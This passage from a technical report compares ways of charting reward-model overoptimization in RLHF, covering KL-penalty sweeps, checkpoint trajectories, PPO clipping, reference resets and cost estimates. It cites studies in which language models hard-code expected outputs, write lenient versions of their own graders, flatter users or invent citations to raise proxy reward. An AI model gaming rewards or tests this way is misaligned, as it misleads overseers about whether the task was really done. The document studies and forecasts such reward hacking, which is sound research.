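An ideal run can't produce a hook, because even a changing beta only moves it back and forth along one curve. A hook has two different proxy rewards at the same KL, so the checkpoint with the lower reward can't be a tilted policy. Suppose a run passes 8 nats with a proxy reward of 5 as KL rises and 6 as it falls, and the ideal curve's slope there is 0.2 per nat. The earlier checkpoint is then at least 1 / 0.2 = 5 nats from the tilted policy at 8 nats.

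A developer who stops the run when KL first reaches a target would keep that outward checkpoint. Chan and colleagues warn that this rule may stop a run too early. They inferred this from the shape of the curve, since their own runs did not use early stopping.

Their runs also didn't use a fixed beta. The program started beta at 0.2 and adjusted it to steer KL towards 6 nats. Such a controller can cause an overshoot by itself, because it raises beta only after KL has passed the target. The hook is therefore weak evidence about runs in a fixed-beta sweep.

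A fixed-beta run could still overshoot its final KL for another reason. Early in training, the policy may accidentally drop one of two equally good answers, which can add as much as 0.69 nats of KL. At a beta of 0.1, restoring that answer raises penalized reward by at most 0.07, so training may make larger gains in proxy reward first and restore the answer later. KL would then fall while proxy reward held steady.

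### How PPO limits each step

PPO's clip acts like a penalty on distance from the policy at the start of each cycle, much as the ideal run measures its steps in KL, although PPO never computes that distance. This implicit penalty resets to zero at the start of each cycle, so it slows a run without determining where it converges. With no other penalty, a run can converge only on the answers the proxy scores highest, and its final KL depends on when the developer stops it.

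The clip is also a loose limit, because the usual 20% applies to each token separately. If each token in a 50-token answer becomes 20% more likely, the whole answer becomes 1.2^50, or about 9,100, times more likely without any token passing its limit.

PPO's clip has no effect on the first weight update after sampling, because the new and old policies are still identical and no token has reached the limit. That update is an ordinary policy gradient step. The clip can affect only later updates, so more passes over each batch, or a higher learning rate, should let moderately good answers catch up further with the best ones.

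Chan and colleagues used a clip of 20% on every task, with 4 passes per batch for film reviews and summaries and 10 for dialogue. They used the same settings for every method they compared on a task, so their experiments don't measure how much the settings matter. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, made one update per batch with Dr.GRPO, which reduces the method to plain policy gradient. A chart from that setup and one from PPO with 10 passes come from optimizers that limit their steps differently.

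The learning rate and the noise in each update also affect how directly a run moves away from pi_0. For small steps, KL grows with the square of the distance covered. If each update moves the policy 0.001 nats from its predecessor, a hundred updates in the same direction end about 10 nats from pi_0, while a hundred in unrelated directions end only about 0.1 nats away. Gao and colleagues' unpenalized runs seem to have moved fairly directly, since their KL grew with the square of the number of steps. A penalized run takes more updates to reach the same KL, so its route may be less direct, which could help explain Gao's guess that the extra steps do something odd.

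### Penalties that move during the run

Many developers choose a KL target and let the program adjust beta to reach it, an approach that dates back to Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 work on fine-tuning language models from human preferences. If the run settles, the resulting policy can be used as a point in a sweep of fixed penalties, at beta's final value.

It is harder to tell whether such a run has settled. The controller holds KL near the target whether or not the policy has stopped changing, so a flat KL is weak evidence of settling. A steady beta and a steady proxy reward are better signs. If the policy is still slowly learning to produce a rare high-scoring answer, proxy reward will creep upwards at constant KL, and the controller will probably have to keep raising beta to hold KL at the target.

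Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, extended the idea from KL to the rewards themselves. Developers often add up the scores of several reward models, each for a different quality, such as helpfulness or safety. Moskovitz and colleagues argue that early stopping works badly for these sums because each component stops being a good guide at a different value, which they call its proxy point.

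They tested this with GPT-2 writing the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured the overlap in wording with the real reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking or informing. The gold measure was an average of other automatic scores for word quality and variety. When they trained on either reward alone, without a KL penalty, the gold measure rose and then fell. They fitted a surface to the gold measure as a function of both rewards, and its highest point differed from the pair of proxy points found by training on each reward separately. None of their runs reached that highest point, so it is a prediction.

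To illustrate the difficulty, suppose two reward models, A and B, score answers independently, and under pi_0 each model's scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Tilting the policy toward one model with strength s raises that model's mean score to s and the KL divergence from pi_0 to s²/2 nats. Suppose also that the proxy points are 1 for A and 3 for B.

| Policy | Score on A | Score on B | KL |
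|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, stopped when A reaches its proxy point | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal weights, stopped when B reaches its proxy point | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| B weighted three times as heavily as A | 1 | 3 | 5 |

With equal weights, no stopping time along the checkpoint trajectory gets both scores right. A sweep over fixed values of beta has the same problem, because beta scales both rewards by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

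Moskovitz and colleagues let the reward weights change during training. In one version, the policy stays as close to pi_0 as it can while keeping each reward at or above its proxy point. Each reward has a multiplier that rises while the reward is below its proxy point and falls, but never below zero, while it is above. The ideal solution is proportional to pi_0 × exp(m_A × A + m_B × B), where m_A and m_B are the final multipliers. With a single reward and final multiplier m, this is the tilted policy at beta = 1/m, so the constraint gives the same policy as one point of the sweep. With two rewards, it reaches policies that a sweep with fixed weights can't.

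The standard convergence guarantee for such a run covers the average of the policies along the way, so the last checkpoint may still be oscillating around the solution. The guarantee also doesn't carry over to updating a neural network's weights. Moskovitz and colleagues query the gold measure to locate the proxy points, in one version during training, so the gold measure helps steer the policy and can't also serve as an independent evaluation.

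### Replacing the reference policy

A reference reset replaces the reference policy with the current policy every R training steps. This drops the KL penalty to zero, so the policy can move again. If the reference were replaced in every cycle, the penalty would resemble PPO's step control.

In theory, resetting the reference policy has the same effect as lowering the penalty. If each stretch of training between resets converges, the first ends at the policy proportional to pi_0 × exp(r / beta), the second multiplies that by exp(r / beta) again, and after i stretches the policy is proportional to pi_0 × exp(i × r / beta). This is the tilted policy for a penalty of beta/i, so a run could also reach it by keeping pi_0 as the reference and lowering the penalty to beta/i in stretch i.

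Under the ideal dynamics, the three schedules lie on the same curve even before they converge, so their gold rewards should be identical at matched KL. Five stretches of length T at a beta of 0.3 reach exactly the same tilt strength as one run of length 5T at a beta of 0.06. If each stretch gets 95% of the way to its limit, both end at a strength of 15.8. The schedule that lowers beta in stages reaches only 13.6, because a weaker penalty takes longer to settle.

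Ackermann and colleagues found that the route to a given KL does affect the policy's gold reward. On Reddit summaries, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, they trained a one-billion-parameter policy with six fixed KL penalties (beta from 0.03 to 0.08), and with resets every 200 steps. When they plotted gold reward against KL from pi_0, resets gave more reward than any fixed beta. The staged schedule clearly improved on a fixed beta but didn't match the resets.

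They also compared a fixed beta of 0.06 with resets at a beta of 0.3, which in theory should reach the same policy. At step 1,200 the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. The two runs are slightly mismatched at that step. By their formula, the reset run corresponds to a beta of 0.06 after its fifth stretch, at step 1,000, and to 0.05 after its sixth, at step 1,200. An ideal reset run would therefore have drifted a little further by step 1,200, so the comparison at matched KL is better evidence.

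The advantage was not general. The table gives win rates against reference answers for the tuned version of each method.

| Task | Policy | Fixed beta | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Reddit summaries | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Reddit summaries | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Reddit summaries | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |
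| General instructions | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| General instructions | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| General instructions | Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 52.8% | 49.2% |

On general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano was the judge and the researchers stopped each run early according to its win rate in training, the two methods performed about equally. When they repeated the process for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, with a new starting policy and a new proxy each time, the fixed-beta win rate ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%, a spread far larger than the gap between the methods.

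An earlier PPO experiment in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) found a similar benefit. A one-billion-parameter policy had a win rate of 59.6% on summaries with ordinary PPO and 67.5% when the reference was reset and the proxy stayed frozen. Resetting PPO's value network and optimizer instead gave 60.0%, so a fresh optimizer doesn't explain the gain. These were single runs. Across three full repeats in the same paper, ordinary PPO had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. If the reset run varies as much, the 7.9-point gap is only about two standard deviations of the difference between two runs.

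The 2025 paper also includes a sweep over beta. Tuning beta improved PPO's gold reward, but PPO still fell short of the paper's main method, both in its best score and at matched KL. Because that method retrains the proxy during the run, it optimizes a different target, so the sweep doesn't show whether PPO with a tuned beta would match resets alone. The 2026 experiments test this for Dr.GRPO.

### The flat-optimum explanation

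Ackermann and colleagues think that resets lead the policy to flatter optima, where a small change in its weights barely lowers the proxy reward. In one run with several resets, the size of the policy gradient jumped after each reset while proxy reward climbed. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank. Sharpness, the largest drop in proxy reward among 32 small random changes to the weights, also fell. So did the proxy's loss on pairs of the policy's own answers, which measures how badly the proxy predicts the gold model's choices.

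Their theory connects these by assuming that similar answers have similar true quality. A proxy that gives two near-identical answers very different scores must then be wrong about them, and a policy on a sharp peak samples many such pairs. Let the true scores of two similar answers differ by at most g, and let a share P of the policy's answer pairs be similar but more than K apart on the proxy, with K larger than g. The proxy's loss must then exceed that of a perfect scorer by at least

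2 × (σ(K) − σ(g))² × P

With K = 3, g = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.022. That is small compared with the loss of 0.69 for a proxy that guesses at random, so the bound is weak unless sharp pairs are common.

Their results on the number of steps between resets are more useful for comparing checkpoints with converged policies. In runs of 1,500 steps, waiting longer before each reset generally gave more gold reward at the same KL. If the flat-optimum account is right, a policy that keeps training after its proxy reward has levelled off can improve at the same KL, so checkpoints from the climbing phase would make the proxy look worse than a sweep would. But the researchers tested this on only one model and one task, and found that waits of 400 steps took too much compute to use routinely.

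The proof fits language models imperfectly because it treats an answer as a point in a continuous space, drawn from a bell curve around the policy's average answer, and sentences have no obvious distance between them. The argument also covers only sharp errors. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy could have a broad, flat region that is wrong, and that seeking flatness could then lead the policy into it. They say they know of no such proxy, but a reward model that overrates length is a plausible candidate, since one more sentence of padding changes its score only slightly.

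The explanation also doesn't account for the staged schedule's partial success. Lowering beta in stages recovered some of the gain without any reset, so part of the benefit may come from starting with a strong penalty and weakening it. The researchers suggest that the remaining gap arises because a reset keeps the policy near the good region it has just found, while a penalty measured from pi_0 doesn't. That is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

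### What a point on the chart needs beside its KL

| Record | Why KL alone is not enough |
|---|---|
| KL from the original pi_0, measured afresh after any reset | The KL in the training logs restarts at zero at each reset |
| Whether KL was rising, falling or steady | A run that overshoots passes the same KL twice |
| Mean proxy reward | Different proxy rewards at one KL prove that the policies differ |
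| Beta's value throughout the run | A controller can hold KL steady while the policy changes |
| Algorithm, clip range, passes per batch, learning rate and number of updates | They determine how directly the run travelled and how it weighted good answers |
| The score on each component reward | Equal totals can hide one component that is past its proxy point |
| Sampling temperature in training and in evaluation | KL describes the policy at one temperature, and the graded answers may come from another |

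The temperature in the last row controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. The 2025 experiments graded answers sampled at a temperature of 0.01, which almost always picks the most likely next token. Two policies with the same KL can share their most likely answer but differ greatly in their rarer ones, where a new exploit is likely to appear first.

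## Do the two methods put exploits in the same order?

In theory, the two methods can put the same two exploits in opposite orders. A rare exploit with a very high proxy score should appear early in a sweep over KL penalties and late along a checkpoint trajectory. A search found no experiment that measures when the same exploits appear under both methods, so this prediction seems untested. Most published measurements of when exploits appear come from trajectories, and most of those come from tasks with automatic graders instead of a learned reward model.

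### Four ways to date an onset

An exploit's onset is the point where its share of outputs passes a threshold. An experimenter can measure that point in training steps, KL, mean proxy reward or 1/beta, but only KL and mean proxy reward work on both charts.

If KL rises steadily through a run, ordering exploits by KL gives the same order as ordering them by step. An exploit that appears at step 300 will have a lower KL than one that appears at step 500. The same is true of proxy reward while it keeps rising. The order can change if a run overshoots its final KL, as Chan and colleagues' ordinary PPO runs did. If one exploit appears at step 300 with KL at 9 nats, and another appears at step 800 after KL has fallen back to 7, ordering by KL puts the later exploit first.

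If each run in a sweep reaches its exact optimum, KL and proxy reward both rise as beta falls, so exploits appear in the same order whether the runs are sorted by beta, KL or proxy reward. If the sweep gives a different order from a single run in which KL and proxy reward rise steadily, it must be because the two contain different policies.

### The order in a sweep

Suppose that ordinary answers all have a proxy score of 0 and that an exploit scores D, its margin over them. The tilted policy multiplies the exploit's odds against ordinary answers by exp(D/beta), so

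log(odds at beta) = log(base odds) + D/beta

and the exploit reaches a chosen target odds at

1/beta = log(target odds / base odds) / D

Making an exploit ten times rarer delays it by only 2.3/D, while doubling its margin halves the whole delay. Exploits with large margins therefore appear earlier, even when they are rare.

Suppose the reference policy flatters the user in 1% of its answers and invents a citation in 0.01%, and that flattery has a margin of 1 and invented citations a margin of 4. Flattery reaches target odds of 0.1 when 1/beta is log(9.9)/1 = 2.3, and invented citations reach the same odds at log(1000)/4 = 1.7. Invented citations come first although they start out a hundred times rarer, and they would still come first if they started out another nine times rarer.

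The choice of threshold can reverse this order. The two exploits have equal odds when 1/beta is log(100)/3 = 1.54, where each makes up about 4% of outputs. With a threshold of 3% of outputs, flattery would come first, at 1/beta = 1.13, and the other exploit would follow at 1.44. In a sweep with betas of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, both would cross the threshold between beta = 1 and beta = 0.5.

The average margin isn't always enough to predict when an exploit appears either. If the proxy scores of flattering answers are normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the tilt favours the highest-scoring flattery, which adds (1/beta)²/2 to flattery's log-odds. Flattery would then reach odds of 0.1 at 1/beta = 1.36, well before citations do. Anyone using the formula needs a sample of each exploit's scores as well as its base rate.

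### The order along a trajectory

Softmax policy gradient, the update rule in the earlier three-answer example, changes an answer's logit at a rate equal to the answer's current probability times its advantage over the policy's average reward. The average proxy reward at the start is 0.0104, so flattery's logit rises at 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, about 25 times faster than that of citations, which rises at 0.0001 × 3.99 = 0.0004. As a rule of thumb, the exploit with the larger product of base rate and margin appears first. Citations would need a margin about a hundred times that of flattery for their logit to rise as fast at the start.

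The table dates both exploits at 10% of outputs, using exact averages and no KL penalty in the trajectory.

| Method | Flattery | Invented citations |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | Never; its share peaks at 5.4% | 1/beta of 1.77, KL of 0.64, proxy reward of 0.45 |
| Trajectory | Time 47, KL of 0.14, proxy reward of 0.10 | Time about 16,000, KL of 4.7, proxy reward of 1.3 |

In the sweep, flattery reaches odds of 0.1 against ordinary answers, but by then citations make up almost half of the outputs. On a chart of shares, flattery would never look like a serious problem.

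The difference could easily mislead a team that builds detectors for exploits in the order they appear in a trajectory. At a beta of 0.5, the converged policy has a KL of 1.55 nats, invents citations in 22% of its answers and flatters in 5%. The checkpoint at the same KL invents citations in about 0.05% of its answers and flatters in 49%.

An ideal natural-gradient run would follow the sweep's order, because its checkpoints are tilted policies. PPO probably behaves like something between natural gradient and softmax policy gradient. The order in which PPO learns exploits also depends on which responses it samples, and an early batch is far more likely to contain flattery than an invented citation.

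Fixing one exploit also affects the two charts differently. If the developer repairs the proxy so that flattery scores 0, citations reach 10% of outputs at a time of about 1,250 in the trajectory instead of 16,000, because the policy no longer converges on flattery first. In the sweep, their onset barely moves, from 1.77 to 1.75. A developer who patches the first exploit seen in a trajectory can therefore expect the next one much sooner than the original chart showed.

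### Do rare exploits arrive late in real runs?

The cleanest test of base rates is in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report by Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted model training. The researchers asked a language model with about one billion parameters to write a story about an ancient forest, and secretly rewarded a different word in each experiment. Each experiment ran for 100 training steps with 128 answers per step, and they recorded when half of the answers contained the rewarded word.

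Every word earned the same kind of bonus, so rarer words arrive later under both rules, and only the timing can distinguish the rules. The wait grows with the logarithm of the starting odds against a word under an ideal tilt, and roughly in inverse proportion to the word's starting rate under softmax policy gradient. The last two columns below apply each rule to a two-answer model, with the speed set to match the word "forgotten".

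| Word | Share at the start | Steps to 50%, observed | Ideal tilt | Softmax policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 47 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 147 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 218 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Just over 100 | 29 | 431 |

The observed times for the more common words fit the ideal tilt. The rarer words lag behind it, but by much less than softmax policy gradient predicts. This would make sense if real training approximates the tilt once a word appears in most batches, but before then depends on the word happening to be sampled. A word sampled 0.16% of the time appears an average of 0.2 times in a batch of 128.

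The evidence is thin because each word had only one run. The starting shares also match whole-number counts out of 640 answers (50, 10, 3, 2 and 1), so the rate for "Tuesday" may come from a single occurrence.

A second set of experiments by Prime Intellect varied the legitimate task. The model had to meet a list of writing constraints, and the secret word was "silver". When the visible score was almost impossible to earn, "silver" reached half of the outputs at step 38. When the model could earn the score easily from the start, this happened at steps 47 and 51. When the model could steadily improve on the visible task, it happened at step 58 in one version and step 77 in another. The step at which an exploit takes over therefore depends on what else the policy can gain. This should affect a sweep too, because the tilt also raises the probability of good honest answers, which compete with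 the exploit for a share of the outputs.

Rewarding one word also changed how often others appeared. Training for "Tuesday" raised the share of stories containing "iron" by 20 percentage points, apparently because stories that name a weekday tend to be a different kind of story. An output type can therefore pass its threshold without being rewarded, because it tends to appear alongside one that is, and an onset chart doesn't show which types were rewarded.

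### A rarer exploit that overtakes a common one

Deng and colleagues observed a case in which frequency gave the wrong order within a trajectory. Their models solved programming problems whose prompts showed a few example tests, and code that passed those examples earned full reward even if it failed the hidden tests. Many of the answers that passed only the examples were honest but incorrect attempts. Far fewer hard-coded the expected outputs, but hard-coding dominated by the end of training.

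Every program that passed the examples earned the same reward, so under either rule the more common type should have stayed ahead. One possible reason it didn't is that hard-coding nearly always passes, while a flawed honest attempt passes only on some problems, so hard-coding has a larger average margin. Another is that a model that has learned to hard-code on one problem can do it on the next, while a particular wrong algorithm is of little use elsewhere. Both simple rules leave out this carry-over between prompts.

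Deng and colleagues' simulator, SimHack, models the carry-over directly. For each training prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, estimated by sampling the untrained policy. At each simulated step, it draws answers, compares each one's reward with the average for its prompt, and adjusts the probabilities on all prompts using influences learned from earlier real runs. Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when hacking would begin in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes. The predicted median onset was off by 11% on average. The simulator's ranking of the recipes correlated at 0.85 with the real ranking, compared with 0.67 for a ranking based on five real runs of each recipe.

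The untrained policy's hacking rate was not enough to predict when hacking would set in, and some policies that hacked more at the start took longer to reach 50%. Sampling more answers per prompt made hacking start earlier, as did training on easy problems first. The prompt orders that the researchers chose with the simulator's help delayed the onset by 97% on average compared with four standard orders. The number of sampled answers and the prompt order affect when an exploit shows up in a trajectory, but not where it belongs in an exact sweep, because neither appears in the formula for the tilted policy.

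The dataset includes runs at KL penalties of 0.001 and 0.01, but the paper does not compare when hacking begins in each. It also tracks one category of hack at a time, so it predicts when hacking will take over but not the order in which several exploits appear.

### Exploits that a run never reaches

A trajectory can also miss an exploit altogether. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed of about 750 coding problems with 26 labelled types of exploit, each with a grader that only that exploit can fool. Under many variants of reinforcement learning, models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the exploitable grader's reward and a secure grader's grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself, and many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts that weak tests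 had let through.

Likewise, in *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to exploit an imperfect automatic reward. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which showed hacking. The fine-tuned models still almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning, but within 100 steps most had learned to, and two had hacking rates above 80%. Of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, only Llama 3.1 stayed near zero.

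The trajectory's rule predicts this sensitivity to base rates. For example, raising an exploit's base odds from one in a million to one in a thousand shortens the wait under softmax policy gradient about a thousandfold, while in a sweep it moves the onset by 6.9/D in 1/beta. But the experiment doesn't include a sweep, and some of the change may come from the models learning the exploit as a general skill.

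A run against a learned reward model may also stop at a mediocre exploit. In the *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) testbed, a model must combine a few numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, such as 24. Under PPO with no KL penalty or limits on sampling, accuracy soon fell to zero, and late in training the policy kept producing certain wrong answers with moderate to high proxy scores. The printed samples include wrong answers that scored between 1.4 and 4.2 and correct ones that scored 6.0 and 8.9.

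The policy resembles the simulated one that settles on padding and never finds a higher-scoring answer. The scores come from different puzzles, though, so they don't prove that a higher-scoring answer was available for the puzzles the policy got wrong.

### Do simple exploits come first?

Length is the exploit best documented in sweeps. Rafailov and colleagues sampled answers to new prompts from each of their preference-trained policies, calculated each answer's log-ratio against the reference policy, and used a linear regression to measure how much of the variation in log-ratio answer length explained. Length explained more at smaller KL budgets and in smaller models. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies on simple features first.

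This measurement gives length's share of the change in the policy, so it doesn't show that length is the first exploit to appear in a sweep. Length could explain a smaller share at high KL while answers continued to grow longer. In theory, with a frozen proxy, changing beta rescales the tilted policy's log-ratios without altering how well length explains them, as long as the test uses the same answers to the same prompt. The trend must therefore come from something else. This could be because the policies sampled different answers at different KLs, and because preference training without a separate reward model effectively learns a different reward in each run. A PPO sweep with a frozen proxy might not show the trend.

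The 2.8-billion-parameter model still overoptimized when the researchers added a correction for length to its training, so length was evidently one exploit among several. At low KL, the corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one.

EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* comes closest to listing when each type of exploit first appears. The researchers fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on examples of some exploits and, at a series of checkpoints, measured how often it used ten other types. At the first checkpoint they saw two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, each of a different type. Four types didn't appear until at least step 25. These were mostly the more complicated ones, although the researchers say the pattern isn't clear-cut. They used supervised fine-tuning without a reward, so the order reflects how readily the model generalized from the examples and is weak evidence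 of the order in which exploits appear when a policy is trained against a proxy reward.

They also found that an exploit type can change after it first appears. At step 15, 63% of the 56 successful exploits seemed accidental, because the model's written reasoning contained no exploit-related words. By step 44, only 17% of 192 did. Accidental exploits could therefore start well before deliberate ones of the same type.

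The researchers tried using importance sampling to estimate when exploits emerge while they are still rare. They prompted the model with the opening of a reasoning trace that tends to lead to an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that opening itself. At the first checkpoint the estimate was 100,000 times too low. An error this large would ruin a forecast for a trajectory. In the sweep's formula it would shift 1/beta by 11.5/D, which could still be a large error for an exploit with a small margin.

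### Penalties and the first loophole

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied the time to a first exploit across a range of penalties, though not KL penalties. They built simulations of real regulations, such as airline ticket rules, with later amendments removed. A language model proposed strategies, a simulator scored the results, and training rewarded the better ones. Whenever the model found a loophole, the researchers added a rule to close it. They then checked how many of the historical amendments matched a loophole the model had found, which they call recall.

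The sweep multiplied the points deducted for bad outcomes, such as an account suspension, by factors from 0 to 20. Larger deductions delayed the first successful loophole but barely changed recall. Each setting is a different proxy, because changing the deductions changes the reward itself. Larger deductions lower the margin of risky exploits but not of safe ones, which could change the order of exploits even at a constant beta.

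They also tested KL penalties at five strengths from 0.001 to 0.5 in three of the environments. Average recall was between 0.67 and 0.73, compared with 0.70 without a penalty. Each environment's recall moved in steps of 0.1, so these averages are within about one loophole in thirty of the unpenalized result. Training lasted only ten rounds, and the penalized runs may not have come close to converging. Many of the loopholes were also easy for the reference policy to find, and a KL penalty has little effect on exploits that the policy already produces. Across all 32 historical environments, sampling from the untrained model with the same budget recovered 54% of the amendments, against 61% with reinforcement learning.

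Sampling temperature affected recall more than the KL penalty did. Recall was 0.57 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.80 at 1.5. This fits the idea that sampling determines which exploits a run finds, though the evidence comes from the same three environments.

The paper does report an order of discovery, for one environment about drug patents. The model first found the loophole Congress closed in 2003, then the one the Supreme Court restricted in 2013, then several that reformers have proposed closing but legislators haven't closed. Liu and colleagues call this a tendency, not a guarantee. Their method also partly creates the sequence, because closing each loophole forces the model to look for another. In a run with a frozen proxy, the first exploit stays open and can hide the rest.

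Proxy reward would be a poor way to tell when the model made these discoveries. In five environments where the researchers trained the model for 100 rounds, the best score came at rounds 0, 1, 12, 36 and 50, but the model kept finding new loopholes until the end.

### Does the order carry over to a larger model?

A stronger reference policy changes the base rates in both rules. An exploit that requires several correct steps might almost never appear in a small model's answers but appear in one in a thousand of a larger model's. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that more capable models hack their rewards in more sophisticated ways. In simpler reinforcement learning agents, a modest rise in capability has sometimes led to a sudden change in behaviour and a sharp fall in true reward. With either method,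 a developer who ranks exploits on a small model may therefore miss the one that matters most in a large model.

SimHack successfully predicted a 4-billion-parameter model's onsets from a 0.6-billion-parameter model's runs, which is evidence in the other direction. But in that test both models could already find the exploit, which was to write their own lenient version of the grading function. The simulator got its starting rates from samples of the larger model taken before training, so it needed only the dynamics from the small model.

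## What does each method cost, and can the sweep be approximated?

Most of a sweep's extra cost comes from training. A sweep needs fewer evaluations than a trajectory and usually less storage, so the difference in cost depends on who grades the answers as well as on the number of betas. Several shortcuts approximate a sweep using one trained policy or none, but most become unreliable at high KL or on rare exploits, where a developer most needs the chart.

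### Two cost formulas

Suppose one training step costs c and evaluating one policy costs e. A trajectory of T steps with m checkpoints costs

seeds × ( T × c + m × e )

and a sweep over k betas costs

seeds × ( [ T(beta_1) + … + T(beta_k) ] × c + k × e )

A seed here is one repeat of the whole procedure with different random numbers, and T(beta) is the number of steps a run at that beta takes to converge.

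With runs of 3,000 steps, eight betas, three seeds and 20 checkpoints per trajectory, the trajectory method takes 9,000 training steps and the sweep takes 72,000. However, the trajectory method requires evaluating 60 policies, compared with 24 for the sweep.

Deng and colleagues' published figures give a rough estimate of the compute needed for training. They used about 9,000 hours on Nvidia A100 GPUs to train 325 policies for a total of 75,399 steps. Their 4-billion-parameter model accounted for a third of the steps and two-thirds of the hours. In the main set of runs, it used about 0.25 GPU-hours per step, compared with 0.056 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. A typical step sampled 256 programs and graded them with automatic tests, so a PPO run with a learned reward model and a value network would need a somewhat different amount of compute.

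For evaluation, Coste and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters to generate 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, then scored them with the proxy and gold models. They report that this took about 700 A100 hours, or about 0.056 hours per thousand answers.

| Item | Trajectory | Sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 9,000 | 72,000 |
| Training at 0.25 GPU-hours per step | 2,250 GPU-hours | 18,000 GPU-hours |
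| Policies to evaluate | 60 | 24 |
| Grading by reward models, 4,000 answers per policy | 13 GPU-hours | 5 GPU-hours |
| Grading by people, 500 comparisons per policy | 30,000 comparisons | 12,000 comparisons |
| Storage for 4 billion weights at 16 bits each | 480 GB | 192 GB |

With reward models as graders, the sweep costs eight times as much as the trajectory. Evaluation adds little to either total, even if a larger policy costs several times Coste and colleagues' price. Human grading narrows the gap. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour and $1 per comparison, the trajectory costs $34,500 and the sweep $48,000, only 1.4 times as much. Evaluating only ten checkpoints per seed would cut the trajectory's cost to $19,500, making the sweep about 2.5 times as expensive.

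The trajectory can also take less storage than the sweep. To extend a run that hasn't converged, a developer needs the optimizer's state as well as the weights. Adam keeps two running averages per weight, and storing these at 32 bits each makes the saved copy about five times as large as the weights alone. Keeping all 24 sweep runs resumable would take 960 GB. Deng and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small set of weights added to a fixed model. This would shrink every figure in the last row.

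### Steps to convergence depend on beta

The figure of 72,000 assumes that every run needs the same 3,000 steps. In the ideal dynamics described earlier, a penalized run takes about 3/beta units of time to come within 5% of its final tilt, so a run at a tenth of the beta takes ten times as long.

Convergence theory for natural policy gradient gives the same scaling. It covers a bonus for varied answers, which is equivalent to a KL penalty after an adjustment to the scores. According to *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024), the error after n steps shrinks at least as fast as

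(1 − step size × coefficient)^n

With a step size of 0.1 and a coefficient of 0.1, each step removes 1% of the error, so reducing the error to a twentieth of its initial value takes about 300 steps. With a coefficient of 0.01, it takes about 3,000. The same paper cites a sharper analysis of the late stage of training that halves both counts, so the ratio is still ten to one.

In principle, larger steps would remove this dependence. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) allows the step size to grow as the coefficient shrinks. For a problem with a single decision, its update is a weighted geometric average of the current policy and the tilted policy, and the largest permitted step reaches the optimum in one update. PPO can't do this because its clip and the noise in its sampled scores limit the step at any beta.

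Suppose the eight betas are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.2 down to 0.01. If the run at 0.01 converges in 3,000 steps, the run at 0.2 needs only 150. The sweep then takes about 8,300 steps per seed, or 25,000 for three seeds, if each run stops when it converges. If the run at 0.2 takes 3,000 steps to converge, the run at 0.01 needs 60,000, and the sweep takes about 500,000 for three seeds. So 72,000 could be too high or much too low, depending on how long the low-beta runs take to converge.

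The trajectory doesn't need the full 3,000 steps either, because an ideal run without a penalty reaches a tilt of 1/beta in about a third of the time a penalized run takes to settle there. In the case that needs fewer steps, one seed of the trajectory would therefore take about 1,000 steps compared with the sweep's 8,300, again a factor of about eight.

### Imitating another beta while sampling

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, train one policy at one beta and then imitate other betas when they sample from it. The tilted policy's log-ratio against the reference policy is the proxy score divided by beta, plus a constant for each prompt. Multiplying that log-ratio by a number λ has the same effect as dividing beta by λ, so

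pi_(beta/λ)(y) = pi_0(y) × [ pi_beta(y) / pi_0(y) ]^λ / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting λ to 0 gives the reference policy and setting it to 1 gives the trained policy. Setting it to 2 imitates a policy trained at half the beta. For whole answers this is exact, provided that the trained policy is the true optimum for its own beta.

Nobody can compute Z over every possible answer, so Liu, Guo and colleagues apply the formula one token at a time. A language model gives each candidate for the next token a raw score, or logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. At each position they sample from

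λ × trained logit + (1 − λ) × reference logit

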